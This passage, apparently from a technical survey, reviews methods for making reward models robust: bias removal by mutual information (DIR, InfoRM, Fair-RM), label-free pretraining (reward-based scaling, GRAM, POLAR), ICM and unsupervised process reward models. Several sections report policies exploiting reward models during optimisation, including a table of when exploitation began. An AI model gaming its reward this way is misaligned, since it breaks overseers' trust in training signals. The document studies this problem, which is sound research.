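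Suppose the preferred response is longer in half the pairs, and the classifier is right 90% of the time with 90% confidence. I_CLUB is then 0.88 nats, although the true mutual information is 0.37 nats. Such an overestimate can still push training in the right direction, but an underestimate is more serious. I_CLUB is guaranteed to be an upper bound when q matches the true probabilities, but a poor classifier that always answers 50% gives zero even if h perfectly reveals which response is longer. DIR therefore removes what its two-layer classifier can find, and other traces of the bias may remain.

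Li and colleagues trained reward models with different length penalties on 80,000 pairs. Surface cues usually favour the better response in the easy part of RM-Bench, but not in the hard part.

| Penalty strength λ | RewardBench | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard | Correlation of score with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 91.0% | 89.2% | 42.8% | 0.53 |
| 1 | 92.0% | 88.9% | 47.9% | 0.47 |
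| 10 | 87.0% | 74.9% | 64.4% | 0.41 |

At λ = 1, the setting used in the main experiments, accuracy on hard pairs was still below chance. A penalty ten times as strong greatly narrowed the gap between easy and hard results, a clear sign of less reliance on style, but lowered the RewardBench score by 4 points. Some correlation with length remained, though part of it may be legitimate, since a fuller answer can be both longer and better.

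The Llama 3.1 policy trained with DIR averaged 66.2% on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and coding, compared with 62.8% for its starting version. About three-quarters of that gain came from one trivia test, and the average gain on the other eight was 0.9 points. With an older Llama 3 policy, the gains were spread more widely, and the average rose from 55.7% to 59.3%. Neither policy trained with InfoRM beat its starting version. In a separate test on difficult chat prompts, the Llama 3.1 policy trained with DIR won 54.3% of comparisons with its starting version and used 679 tokens per answer instead of 754.

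The sycophancy experiment is the best comparison of a general bottleneck with a named penalty. Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to some of the training responses. They varied how many responses had the phrase and how often it appeared in the preferred response. They then tested the reward models on unaltered pairs and on pairs in which the rejected response began with the phrase. Averaging their results over all nine training settings gives the following accuracies.

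| Reward model | Unaltered pairs | Phrase added to the rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.4% | 85.7% |
| InfoRM | 87.7% | 88.3% |
| DIR | 87.9% | 90.0% |

InfoRM, which had no information about which phrase to ignore, gained about 60% as much as DIR on the altered pairs. Almost all of DIR's advantage over InfoRM appeared where the test contained the named bias.

Reward models can learn a format bias from very few examples. In another experiment, 0.7% of the training pairs contained the same response with and without bold, with the bold version wrongly labelled as better. The ordinary reward model then preferred bold text 89% of the time, while DIR preferred it 51% of the time. Deleting the false pairs reduced this bias equally well, to 49%, but accuracy on the rest of RewardBench was lower than with DIR in every category.

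Removing several biases at once is harder. In a test where 40% of the training responses contained the sycophantic phrase, usually the preferred ones, ordinary training scored 82.6% on the altered pairs. DIR scored 88.6% with a sycophancy penalty alone and 84.4% with an added length penalty. Adding the length penalty removed most of the sycophancy penalty's benefit on that test, although the combined model scored highest on RM-Bench.

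### Fair-RM and sensitive categories

The same idea can apply to social groups or types of harm. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) found statistically significant differences between groups in the scores of all eight leading reward models it tested. Fair-RM, introduced in *GUARD*, reduces the mutual information between the reward and a sensitive category. An adversary is trained to predict the category from the reward, while the reward model is trained to prevent this. Reinforcement learning then adds a curiosity bonus to keep the policy's responses varied.

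*GUARD* reports nearly neutral results on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, two tests of stereotyping, and extends the method to 19 categories in a safety dataset. Removing all information about a category from the reward is risky when the category affects how good a response is, because a reward that is independent of the type of harm cannot reflect that one type is more serious than another. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) instead requires the reward model to rank responses equally accurately for every group, which still allows average scores to differ between groups.

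### What developers must know in advance

All four methods need preference labels, but they differ in what else a developer must supply.

| Method | Needed besides preference labels | What the method suppresses |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | A penalty strength and a layer size | Features that predict the labels too weakly for their cost |
| Prompt-free split | Other prompts, with a weight for each | Preferences that hold whatever the prompt |
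| DIR | Named biases, with a value for every pair | Information about those biases |
| Fair-RM | A sensitive category for every example | Information about that category |

DIR is the better choice when a developer knows the bias and can measure it. Length and bold text are easy to measure, but measuring misplaced confidence or subtle flattery would require another model or more human labels. A policy may also switch from the targeted bias to another, as Lamparth and colleagues found with a length penalty. DIR's length experiments do not measure whether this happened.

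InfoRM needs no such list, but it may discard features that only become important later. Yang and colleagues' GRM took the opposite approach and improved accuracy on shifted data by preserving pretrained features that the preference labels did not require. Both methods can help if InfoRM's bottleneck mostly removes chance details and GRM mostly protects general knowledge, but nobody has tested that explanation. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a middle course in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*. They assume that both spurious and genuine hidden variables produce the text, try to recover the two kinds separately, and train the reward model on the recovered variables.

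### How much distribution shift the tests contain

InfoRM's accuracy tests involve distribution shift, because RewardBench and the other three benchmarks differ from its training data in both prompts and responses. Mao and colleagues' RewardBench evaluation does too. DIR's sycophancy test is narrower, because it uses the same kind of data throughout and changes how often one known phrase appears in the better response. It therefore measures resistance to that phrase more than general robustness.

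Policy-induced shift is harder to assess. Best-of-32 sampling moves a policy by at most about 2.5 nats of KL divergence, so Mao and colleagues' result covers only mild optimisation. InfoRM's experiment with a gold model provides the strongest evidence because it tracks quality, as the gold model scores it, while the policy moves away from its starting point. The experiments with human preference data report win rates and task scores, but not the reward model's accuracy on newly labelled responses from the trained policy.

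*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) used several reward models to choose training data for policies and found no correlation between the reward models' average benchmark accuracy and the policies' results. The most accurate reward model often produced a worse policy than reward models corrected for bias.

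## Training reward models on raw text

InfoRM, DIR and the other methods with mutual-information terms still need labels to learn which response is better. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) use ordinary web pages instead. Their method, reward-based scaling, cuts a passage in two and trains the reward model to score its actual continuation above continuations from other passages.

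Training reward models on raw text is meant to avoid both the cost of preference labels and the errors in them. By one estimate, GPT-4o could write and judge the roughly 850,000 pairs in ten common preference datasets for about $5,700, or less than a cent per pair. But judges of any kind disagree and make mistakes, and a reward model can learn those mistakes.

### Reward-based scaling

The training text comes mainly from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages filtered for quality. Fan and colleagues join the pages end to end and cut the result into passages of 1,536 tokens. The first 512 tokens of each passage serve as the prompt and the other 1,024 as the response.

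In a batch of B passages, the reward model scores every beginning with every continuation. For each beginning xᵢ, the true continuation yᵢ counts as preferred and the other B − 1 continuations count as rejected. The loss has two parts:

- the Bradley–Terry loss, −log σ( s(xᵢ, yᵢ) − s(xᵢ, yⱼ) ), averaged over every i and every j ≠ i;
- a centring penalty, which is 0.01 times the sum of the average squared score of the true continuations and the average squared score of the rejected ones.

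Suppose a batch has three passages, about the height of a room, the path of a light ray and prime numbers. The reward model gives these scores:

| Beginning | Room continuation | Light continuation | Primes continuation | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.22 |
| Light | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.50 |
| Primes | 1.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 | 0.81 |

The beginning about primes has the highest loss because the model scores the room continuation above the true one. The average Bradley–Terry loss is 0.51 and the penalty is 0.01. Adding 10 to all nine scores would not change the Bradley–Terry loss but would raise the penalty to 2.1, so the penalty keeps scores near zero.

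Each continuation is right for one beginning and wrong for all the others. A reward model that scored texts on polish alone, ignoring the beginning, would therefore gain in one row exactly the margin it lost in another. Its average loss could not fall below 0.69, the loss from guessing. Ordinary preference pairs lack this property, so Mao and colleagues had to separate out the prompt-related part of the reward.

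### What the loss rewards

For a given beginning x, let p(y|x) be the probability that text y follows it, and q(y) the probability that y appears as a rejected continuation. Take any two texts, a and b. Comparisons that prefer a occur in proportion to p(a|x)·q(b), and comparisons that prefer b occur in proportion to p(b|x)·q(a). The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the predicted probability of preferring a equals the share of comparisons that do prefer it. This happens when

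s(x, a) − s(x, b) = log( p(a|x) / q(a) ) − log( p(b|x) / q(b) ).

One formula meets this condition for every pair of texts at once:

s(x, y) = log( p(y|x) / q(y) ) + C(x).

C(x) can be any constant for each prompt, because the loss compares only scores for the same prompt. If the rejected continuations are drawn independently from the whole corpus, q(y) is the frequency of y in the corpus. The logarithm is then the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the prompt and the response, and its average over all true pairs is their mutual information. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) derive this result in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a follow-up on images and captions. The result describes the best possible score without the centring penalty, and a real network only approximates that score.

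If a continuation follows a certain beginning 100 times as often as it appears in general, its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with that beginning is log 100, or 4.6 nats. The low-perplexity rule that Clymer and colleagues tested uses only p(y|x), the probability of the continuation given the beginning. PMI also divides by q(y), the continuation's probability in general, which removes the advantage of text that would be predictable anywhere.

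PMI is also equal to log( p(x|y) / p(x) ), so a response scores highly if reading it makes the prompt much easier to guess. The loss therefore measures how well a text fits its prompt. Fit often correlates with quality, since an answer to a different question fits badly. One FineMath page asks for the height of a room with a 24 by 48 foot floor and a space diagonal of 56 feet. The answer, 16, probably follows this problem far more often than other problems, so it should score higher than 17.

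Training on preference labels also seems to teach a reward model to favor continuations that fit the preceding text. Fan and colleagues used a Skywork reward model, trained on curated preference pairs, to score continuations in a sample of their web text. The true continuations scored about 4 points higher on average than the others.

However, a text can fit its prompt well without being good. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose 90% of texts on every topic are correct, and texts about primes make up half of the texts that follow a certain prompt but only 1% of the corpus. A correct text about primes has a ratio of (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9), or 50. An incorrect one has a ratio of (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1), which is also 50. Both score 3.9, because the share of correct texts cancels out. The loss penalises an error only if it makes the text fit its prompt less well.

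The proposed remedy is to use edited copies as the rejected texts, for instance by changing "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". In the simple model, if every edit makes a correct text incorrect or an incorrect text correct, the correct version scores higher by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

The researchers tested this by training a single linear layer on top of a frozen vision-language model. The largest version scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, a benchmark of judgements about images, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. They trained the linear layer without preference labels, but used a labelled benchmark to choose which of the vision-language model's layers would supply its input.

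Unrelated captions worked much worse than edited captions as rejected texts. A 2-billion-parameter model trained only on unrelated captions reached 99% accuracy on its training task but 55.9% on another benchmark, slightly below the 56.3% it scored before training. Training on edited captions gave 58.2%. A caption of a different image is easy to reject, and Li and colleagues found that the model had relied more on length and style.

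Fan and colleagues' rejected texts are harder to tell from the chosen ones because many passages in a batch come from the same part of the web text. This means the draws are not independent, and q(y) is closer to how common a text is among neighbouring passages. A shared topic raises both p(y|x) and q(y), so its effect largely cancels out and the score depends on a closer match between beginning and continuation. PMI is therefore only a rough description of what their reward models learn.

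### Results on RewardBench 2

Fan and colleagues trained on 11 million tokens, or about 7,200 passages. With Llama 3.2 3B as the backbone, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by up to 7.7 points overall, 16.1 on mathematics, 5.4 on safety and 7.4 on the remaining subjects. The baseline is the same backbone with an untrained reward head. Each gain is taken from the highest point on a training curve, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

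Before training, the model averaged about 26% across five random reward heads (95% confidence interval 22.3% to 29.7%), close to the 25% that guessing gives on most of the benchmark. After training, it scored 36.2%. The improvement is probably real, but a Skywork model of the same size trained on labelled pairs scores 74.7%.

The method also worked with other backbones, reaching 33.2% with Llama 3.2 1B, 46.2% with Qwen 2.5 3B and 57.0% with Qwen 2.5 7B. The two Qwen models had an advantage because their developers had already tuned them to follow instructions.

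The gain on safety is surprising because many preferred responses in that part of the benchmark are refusals. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" contains much less information about the request than a harmful answer does, so the harmful answer should have the higher PMI. Mathematical web pages contain few requests that anyone should refuse, so the safety scores depend on how the network generalises. Training may have helped the network make better use of features the backbone already had, but nobody has tested this.

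The next table compares the standard recipe with versions that each change one part of it. All use Llama 3.2 3B, and the figures are the highest gains, in percentage points.

| Version | Mathematics | Safety | Other subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, batch of 32 | +16.1 | +5.4 | +7.4 | +7.7 |
| Batch of 16 | +10.7 | +8.3 | +7.7 | +6.7 |
| Batch of 8 | +9.6 | +3.4 | +0.6 | +1.0 |
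| Different web collection (InfiMM-WebMath) | +14.2 | +4.4 | +5.1 | +5.3 |
| No cuts within sentences | +4.6 | +1.7 | +3.5 | +0.8 |
| No centring penalty | +16.9 | +5.9 | +8.6 | +6.4 |

A larger batch gets more comparisons from the same text. The full training text yields about 220,000 comparisons in batches of 32 (992 per batch) and about 50,000 in batches of 8 (56 per batch). Results in mathematics kept improving up to a batch size of 32, while results in the other subjects improved little beyond 16.

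The standard recipe cuts passages at a fixed length, often in the middle of a sentence. Cutting only between sentences removed most of the gain. Fan and colleagues think the comparisons became easier because their sentence-based procedure discards many passages and fills each batch with unrelated texts. This explanation fits Li and colleagues' result with unrelated captions. But a cut within a sentence also gives the model a grammatical clue to the right continuation, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

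The penalty on large scores made less difference to benchmark accuracy. Without it, peak gains on individual subjects were slightly higher, but the overall gain was smaller and training was less stable. Most of the evidence for using the penalty comes from best-of-N sampling.

### Best-of-N sampling and later training on labels

In best-of-N sampling, one badly overrated response can displace all the good ones. Fan and colleagues tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, using solutions generated by Llama 3.1 8B. Training with the centring penalty raised the highest accuracy reached at any N by about 5 points, compared with 2.8 points without it. Without the penalty, accuracy also peaked at a small N and fell below that of random choice at larger N, a decline typical of overoptimisation. Fan and colleagues suggest that the penalty prevents a few responses from getting extreme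 scores by accident.

They then tried two of their reward models on four tasks, with up to 32 responses per prompt and three Llama policies of different sizes. Two tasks were mathematical, and the others were recognising hateful statements and following precise instructions. The reward model built on Llama 3.2 3B helped little when the smallest policy wrote the responses but gave clear gains with the larger policies. The one built on Qwen 2.5 7B gave larger and steadier gains.

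Two Skywork reward models, trained on 26 million preference pairs, were usually still better, but the Qwen version matched or beat at least one of them in several comparisons on competition mathematics and hateful statements. Each reward model is scored by its best accuracy at any N, which slightly favours one whose results vary a lot with N. Sampling 32 responses is also only mild optimisation. Fan and colleagues also used the Qwen version to train policies. These improved at mathematics, although an untrained reward head also produced some improvement.

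Web text may be more useful as preparation for labelled training. Fan and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3.2 3B on the same curated preference pairs and measured how much each improved on RewardBench 2.

| Starting model | Mathematics | Safety | Other subjects | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | +19.7 | +8.1 | +1.6 | +6.5 |
| Reward model trained on web text | +21.4 | +24.4 | +2.0 | +10.4 |
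| Instruction-tuned model | +19.4 | +22.6 | +7.8 | +13.1 |

Starting from the web-trained reward model increased the gain from labels by 3.9 points, mostly in safety. An instruction-tuned model was still the better starting point overall. The comparison did not include a model trained on the same web pages with the ordinary next-word loss, so it does not isolate the benefit of ranking continuations.

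Reward-based scaling requires no preference labels, but it depends on a corpus that someone has filtered for quality. The last experiment includes a labelled stage, so the combined method is semi-supervised, like the two other main approaches to pretraining reward models on unlabelled data.

### GRAM

In *GRAM*, Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025) pretrain a generative reward model, which takes a prompt and two responses and outputs "A" or "B" to indicate the better one. During pretraining, the model is given only the prompt and learns to generate both responses, with no label for which is better. This is meant to teach it how responses relate to prompts and how two responses to the same prompt can differ. The model then learns from labelled pairs to choose the better response.

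The second stage uses label smoothing, which treats each label as only 90% certain. If d is the model's score for the labelled answer minus its score for the other one, the loss is

−log σ(d) + 0.1 · d.

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalizes a wide gap. The combined loss is lowest at d = 2.2, where the model is 90% confident, whereas the Bradley–Terry loss alone keeps falling as the gap widens.

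Wang and colleagues used 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback in each stage and ignored the labels in the first stage. The table gives accuracies in per cent with Llama 3.1 8B as the backbone. The second row adds a text-generation loss like the one in Yang and colleagues' GRM.

| Reward model | In-distribution | RewardBench | HHH-Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.3 | 74.1 | 76.0 |
| Ordinary, with a text loss | 72.7 | 77.4 | 79.7 |
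| Generative | 66.8 | 80.0 | 80.3 |
| Generative, with label smoothing | 67.9 | 80.7 | 79.5 |
| GRAM | 70.4 | 85.1 | 85.4 |

GRAM beat the ordinary reward model by 11 points on RewardBench, but more than half of that gain came from the generative format. The comparison with the fourth row is the fairest measure of the unlabelled stage, and it shows gains of 4.4 points on RewardBench and 5.9 on HHH-Alignment. In best-of-N sampling, with a separate reward model as the judge, the other reward models began to choose worse responses once the KL divergence passed about 3 nats. GRAM's choices did not get worse up to 4.5 nats, which corresponds to 244 responses per prompt.

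Another experiment is closer to distribution shift. Wang and colleagues trained reward models for summaries on 5,000 labelled pairs, some of them after pretraining on 100,000 unlabelled pairs. Accuracy was 56.5% without pretraining, 67.4% with general data that excluded summaries, 71.6% with general data that included them, and 74.7% with summaries alone. Pretraining on summaries alone therefore gave an accuracy about 7 points higher than pretraining on the same number of other responses.

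A developer could try the same thing with responses from the current policy. But the summary models also had labels for summaries, whereas under policy-induced shift the labels are for responses from an older policy.

*GRAM-R²* (2025) extends the approach to reward models that produce both a preference and the reasons for it. The model trains itself on unlabelled data and outperforms several ordinary and generative baselines. As with He and colleagues' self-trained reward models, early mistakes can carry over into later training.

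### Learning to tell policies apart

Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, start from the exact solution to the reinforcement-learning objective. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + a constant for each prompt,

where π* is the ideal policy and π₀ the starting one. A reward can therefore express how two policies differ. This led them to pretrain a reward model to recognise whether two responses come from the same policy, a method they call POLAR.

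For each prompt, one language model writes two responses, A₁ and A₂, and another writes B₁. The reward model takes a reference response and a candidate, and training minimises

−log σ( r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B₁) ).

With A₁ as the reference, A₂ should score higher than B₁. No one has to judge the responses, because the developers know which model wrote each one. Dou and colleagues use a large and varied pool of language models, so that the reward model can also distinguish policies it has never seen.

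The derivation for web text also applies here with little change. If the pool is large, the ideal score is roughly the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the reference and the candidate, given the prompt. This score measures how strongly the candidate resembles the work of the reference's author, and the resemblance can be in length, formatting and habitual phrases as well as accuracy.

How closely a text resembles a given author's writing can be a poor guide to its quality. In one test, Li and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer captions written by people over captions a language model wrote for the same images. It scored only 36% on a benchmark where guessing gives about 50%. The model had learned to recognise human writing, but language models had written both responses in each test pair.

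POLAR therefore has a second stage that uses human labels. People rank three responses to each prompt, and the reward model learns to score the second-best above the worst when the best is the reference. To score a policy's responses, the reward model also needs a reference answer for every prompt, written by a person or a strong language model. These reference answers are a substantial source of supervision that ordinary reward models don't need.

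Given the top-ranked response as a reference, the 7-billion-parameter version of POLAR chose the better of two other responses more often than much larger reward models did. Its accuracy was 81.0% on science and engineering questions and 85.5% on creative writing, compared with 54.8% and 57.9% for the best baseline in each category. In one version of the test, the baselines also received the reference, but they had not been trained to use one.

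The ablation shows more clearly what pretraining adds. Dou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy, InternLM3, against different reward models and averaged its scores on 20 benchmarks.

| What the reward model used | 1.8 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Human rankings | 57.6% | 59.7% |
| Human rankings and reference answers | 59.5% | 60.8% |
| Human rankings, reference answers and pretraining | 62.6% | 63.2% |

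The policy scored 56.5% before this training. Pretraining added about 3 points with the smaller reward model and 2.4 with the larger one, while the references added 1.9 and 1.0. A policy fine-tuned directly on the references scored 56.4%, so the references alone did not raise the score. In preference tests, the reward models without pretraining did nearly as well as the full versions, so pretraining helped mainly when the policy trained against the reward models.

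Larger models also became better at the pretraining task, which is to tell policies apart. In tests with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, the loss on this task was proportional to the number of parameters raised to the power −0.0425, so a model ten times as large had a loss about 9% lower. The two finished versions of POLAR had similar accuracy on human preferences, but the larger one trained better policies. It raised Llama 3.1 8B from 47.4% to 56.3% on the 20 benchmarks, while the smaller one raised it to 52.7%.

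## Training reward models on a language model's own judgements

A language model can also produce the labels itself by judging which of two responses is better. A single judgement may be of little use, as Lang and colleagues found when their policy compared its own answers. Newer methods have a language model judge many examples together and look for the set of judgements that fit one another best. Researchers hope that a pretrained model represents concepts such as helpfulness quite well, even if its answer to a single question does not show this.

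### Internal Coherence Maximization

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels a dataset using only a pretrained model and then trains on those labels. The pretrained model has not been tuned on instructions or preferences, so no human preference labels enter the method through it.

Each example is a claim to label True or False. In reward modelling, the claim is that response A is more helpful and harmless than response B. ICM gives a complete set of labels D the score

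U(D) = α · Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all other labelled examples) − I(D).

P is the probability that the pretrained model assigns to label yᵢ for example xᵢ when its prompt contains all the other examples with their labels. The sum of the logarithms of these probabilities is the set's mutual predictability, which is high when the labels follow one rule that the model can infer from the other examples. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" True. The constant α weights predictability against contradictions.

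Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of Australia, with the responses "Canberra" and "Sydney", and another asks for 7 × 8, with the responses "56" and "54". Listing each pair in both orders gives four claims. The probabilities in the table are invented, and α is 1.

| "Canberra" is better | "Sydney" is better | "56" is better | "54" is better | Probability of each label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
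| True | False | True | False | 0.90 | −0.42 |
| False | True | False | True | 0.70 | −1.43 |
| False | True | True | False | 0.50 | −2.77 |
| True | True | True | True | 0.95 | −4.21 |

The correct labels in the top row score highest. The labels in the second row are all wrong, but they still follow a rule (the worse answer wins), so they predict one another better than the mixed labels in the third row do. The last row's labels are the most predictable, because a model that has read "True" three times predicts it again. Only two contradictions keep that row from scoring highest, and each counts twice because the formula compares every pair of examples in both directions.

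Wen and colleagues normally start with α at 50. The all-True row would then score −14.3 and beat the correct row, at −21.1. They found that maximising the score alone did leave many contradictions, so their search also repairs contradictions as it goes. It cannot try every set of labels, since 2,000 examples have 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible sets, and instead it changes a few labels at a time:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
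2. Pick an example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model finds more probable given all the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, compare the consistent ways of labelling the two examples and choose the one with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if U rises. If U falls by Δ, keep the change with probability e^(−Δ/T), where the "temperature" T starts at 10 and declines.

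The temperature lets the search escape from a poor start. The search accepts a change that lowers U by 2 82% of the time at first, but only about 18% of the time after 2,000 steps.

Suppose the search has reached the third row and picks the "Canberra" claim. The model now finds True more probable for that claim, which contradicts the True label on "Sydney". The search compares the two consistent options and keeps the correct one, raising the score from −2.77 to −0.42. If it had picked the "56" claim instead, it might have moved to the second row, which is also an improvement. Correcting only one of the pairs would then lower the score, so the search could easily stay there. In practice, when Wen and colleagues made every initial label wrong on TruthfulQA, the final accuracy fell only moderately.

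### Reward models and assistants trained with ICM

The main tests used Llama 3.1 models and between 2,000 and 2,600 training examples per task. On TruthfulQA and a task of checking school mathematics, fine-tuning on ICM's labels matched fine-tuning on the benchmarks' own labels. On Alpaca, a set of paired chatbot responses, it beat training on crowdworkers' labels and reached 68% accuracy, compared with 53% for CCS, the earlier label-free probe. Wen and colleagues also tested whether a model could tell which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 80%, the same as training on the true labels, and human annotators reached 60%. A method that does not learn from people can therefore outperform them, at least when the pretrained model is already better than they are at the task.

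Preference data for commercial chatbots is harder to label this way, because each example can run to thousands of tokens and they don't all fit in the model's prompt. A larger-scale version of ICM therefore splits the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one, and uses that model to relabel the remaining part. When predictions contradict each other, it keeps the most confident one.

The first version of the paper claimed that a reward model and an assistant trained without human labels both outperformed their human-supervised counterparts. The reward model, built on Claude 3 Haiku, scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for one trained on Anthropic's human labels. The assistant won 60% of comparisons, but the judge was the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The latest version uses Claude 4 Sonnet and makes a weaker claim, that the unsupervised assistant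 matches the human-supervised one on average.

The newer reward-model results help explain the change. Reward models trained on 512 pairs labelled by ICM reached 63% accuracy on RewardBench with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 74% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Training on 5,000 pairs raised these figures to 69% and 79%. Wen and colleagues stress that 5,000 ICM labels beat 512 human labels, by 15.2% with Haiku and 6% with Sonnet, but this comparison gives ICM about ten times as many pairs. With 512 pairs each, the two Sonnet reward models are about equally accurate.

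With 5,000 pairs each, ICM labels were slightly better than human labels for Haiku, but human labels were better on average for Sonnet. The gap was widest on two difficult test sets, Chat-Hard and a debiased mathematics set. Most reward models scored close to chance on these, while Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels reached 66%. ICM can use far more than 5,000 pairs because labelling them takes no human work, but it cannot easily add a distinction that the pretrained model does not already make.

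### Simpler methods do almost as well

In *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested which components of ICM matter. The simplest technique they tried puts a few examples with random labels in the model's prompt. Another, consistent bootstrapping, labels some examples, removes contradictions, puts the results in the prompt to label more examples, and repeats. The table shows the share of the performance gap between a model with no examples or training and one given the benchmarks' own labels that each technique closes.

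| Technique | Labels used in the prompt | Labels used for fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Consistent bootstrapping | 83–100% | 91–99% |

On Alpaca, prompting with a single randomly labelled example brought accuracy within 1 point of the best result from prompting with true labels. A random label contains no information about which response is better, so the example must help by showing the model what the task is. The model could therefore already do most of the task, which makes matching supervised training on these datasets an easy test.

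The match also depends on the amount of data. With about 30,000 examples instead of 2,000, fine-tuning on true labels gained roughly 10 points. The unsupervised techniques gained less, usually nothing, and some fell to 50–55% accuracy. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM at that size, so it might have done better. But they think there is a general reason for the difference, which is that a large set of true labels can teach the model something new.

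They also had trouble reproducing ICM with its official code and settings. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would require true labels to identify it. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

The TruthfulQA result is also weakened by its consistency rule, which requires any two answers to a question to receive the same predicted label if they have the same true label in the benchmark. This leaks some information about the correct labels into a method that is supposed to have none. For example, one question asks for the biggest European city that does not host its national government, and the benchmark labels both "London" and "Saint Petersburg" false. If the model recognises that London is wrong, the rule also marks Saint Petersburg as wrong, which is much harder to judge.

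ICM is also slow. Wen and colleagues report two to four search steps per example, but each step has to re-evaluate every example labelled so far, so the total computation grows with the square of the dataset's size. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter model took Shrivastava and colleagues hours on four high-end GPUs, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

### Unsupervised process reward models

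Step-by-step solutions are also expensive to label, because someone has to check every line. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) train a process reward model without step labels or correct final answers. Their training signal comes from the probabilities a language model gives to the marks "+" (correct) and "−" (incorrect) after each step.

The aim is to locate the first error. For a candidate position j, the method writes "+" after every earlier step and "−" after step j, then stops. If pₜ is the probability of "+" after step t, the score is

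S(j) = log p₁ + … + log pⱼ₋₁ + log(1 − pⱼ).

For a solution with no error, every step gets a "+" and the last term drops out. Suppose a solution has three steps, with probabilities of "+" of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3.

| First error | Product of the probabilities | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 = 0.100 | −2.30 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.180 | −1.71 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 | −0.69 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216 | −1.53 |

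Step 3 has the best score. The four products add up to 1, so they can be read as the model's probabilities for where the first error lies.

Scoring each solution alone in this way is much like asking a language model for its judgement of that solution. Gadetsky and colleagues instead put about 13 marked solutions in one prompt and average their scores. The marks on earlier solutions then affect the probabilities for later ones, so a set of marks scores well if it follows a standard that the model can infer from the earlier ones. This is close to ICM's mutual predictability, except that each solution is scored with only the earlier ones as context.

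The process reward model starts from the same language model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and is trained with reinforcement learning to propose error positions with a high joint score. The training reward includes a bonus for spreading probability across several positions. When the bonus was too small, the proposals quickly became nearly deterministic and reached the highest joint scores, but Gadetsky and colleagues warn that such a model may be exploiting quirks of the score. Once trained, the model reads one solution at a time. The researchers took the solutions from PRM800K and ignored its human labels. The starting model, however, had already been tuned to follow instructions, unlike ICM's Llama models.

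ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in solutions to mathematics problems. The main measure, F1, is the harmonic mean of the model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. In the table, "judge" is the same language model scoring each solution alone, and "uPRM" is the unsupervised process reward model. All figures are percentages.

| Problems | First error found: judge | First error found: uPRM | Correct solutions passed: judge | Correct solutions passed: uPRM | F1: judge | F1: uPRM |
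|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 37 | 44 | 75 | 89 | 49.8 | 58.3 |
| MATH | 33 | 41 | 61 | 72 | 42.8 | 52.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 22 | 35 | 46 | 55 | 29.4 | 42.7 |
| Omni-MATH | 19 | 34 | 44 | 48 | 26.6 | 39.8 |

F1 rose by 8 to 14 points, with the largest gains on the harder problems, but the results are still poor. On Omni-MATH, the new model found the first error in a third of the flawed solutions and reported errors in more than half of the correct ones. Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may trail the best supervised models on this benchmark. They credit the gains to joint scoring, but the judge they compared it with had no training. A comparison with a model trained on solutions scored one at a time would separate the effect of joint scoring from that of training.

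The reward model is more useful for choosing among complete answers. It did about as well as supervised process reward models at picking the best of eight answers. With 256 attempts from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, a search guided by the reward model's scores beat a majority vote by 6.9 points. When larger models generated the answers, a majority vote was much harder to beat.

### Which reward model the policy exploited first

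Gadetsky and colleagues then trained policies against their model and against a supervised model with the same backbone, trained on the same solutions but with PRM800K's human labels. A third group of policies received a reward only for a correct final answer. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and the step, out of 532 in a full training run, at which the policy began to exploit the reward.

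| Policy | Rewarded for correct answers | Supervised model | Unsupervised model | Exploited: supervised | Exploited: unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7% | no usable policy | 48.6% | about 30 | about 100 |
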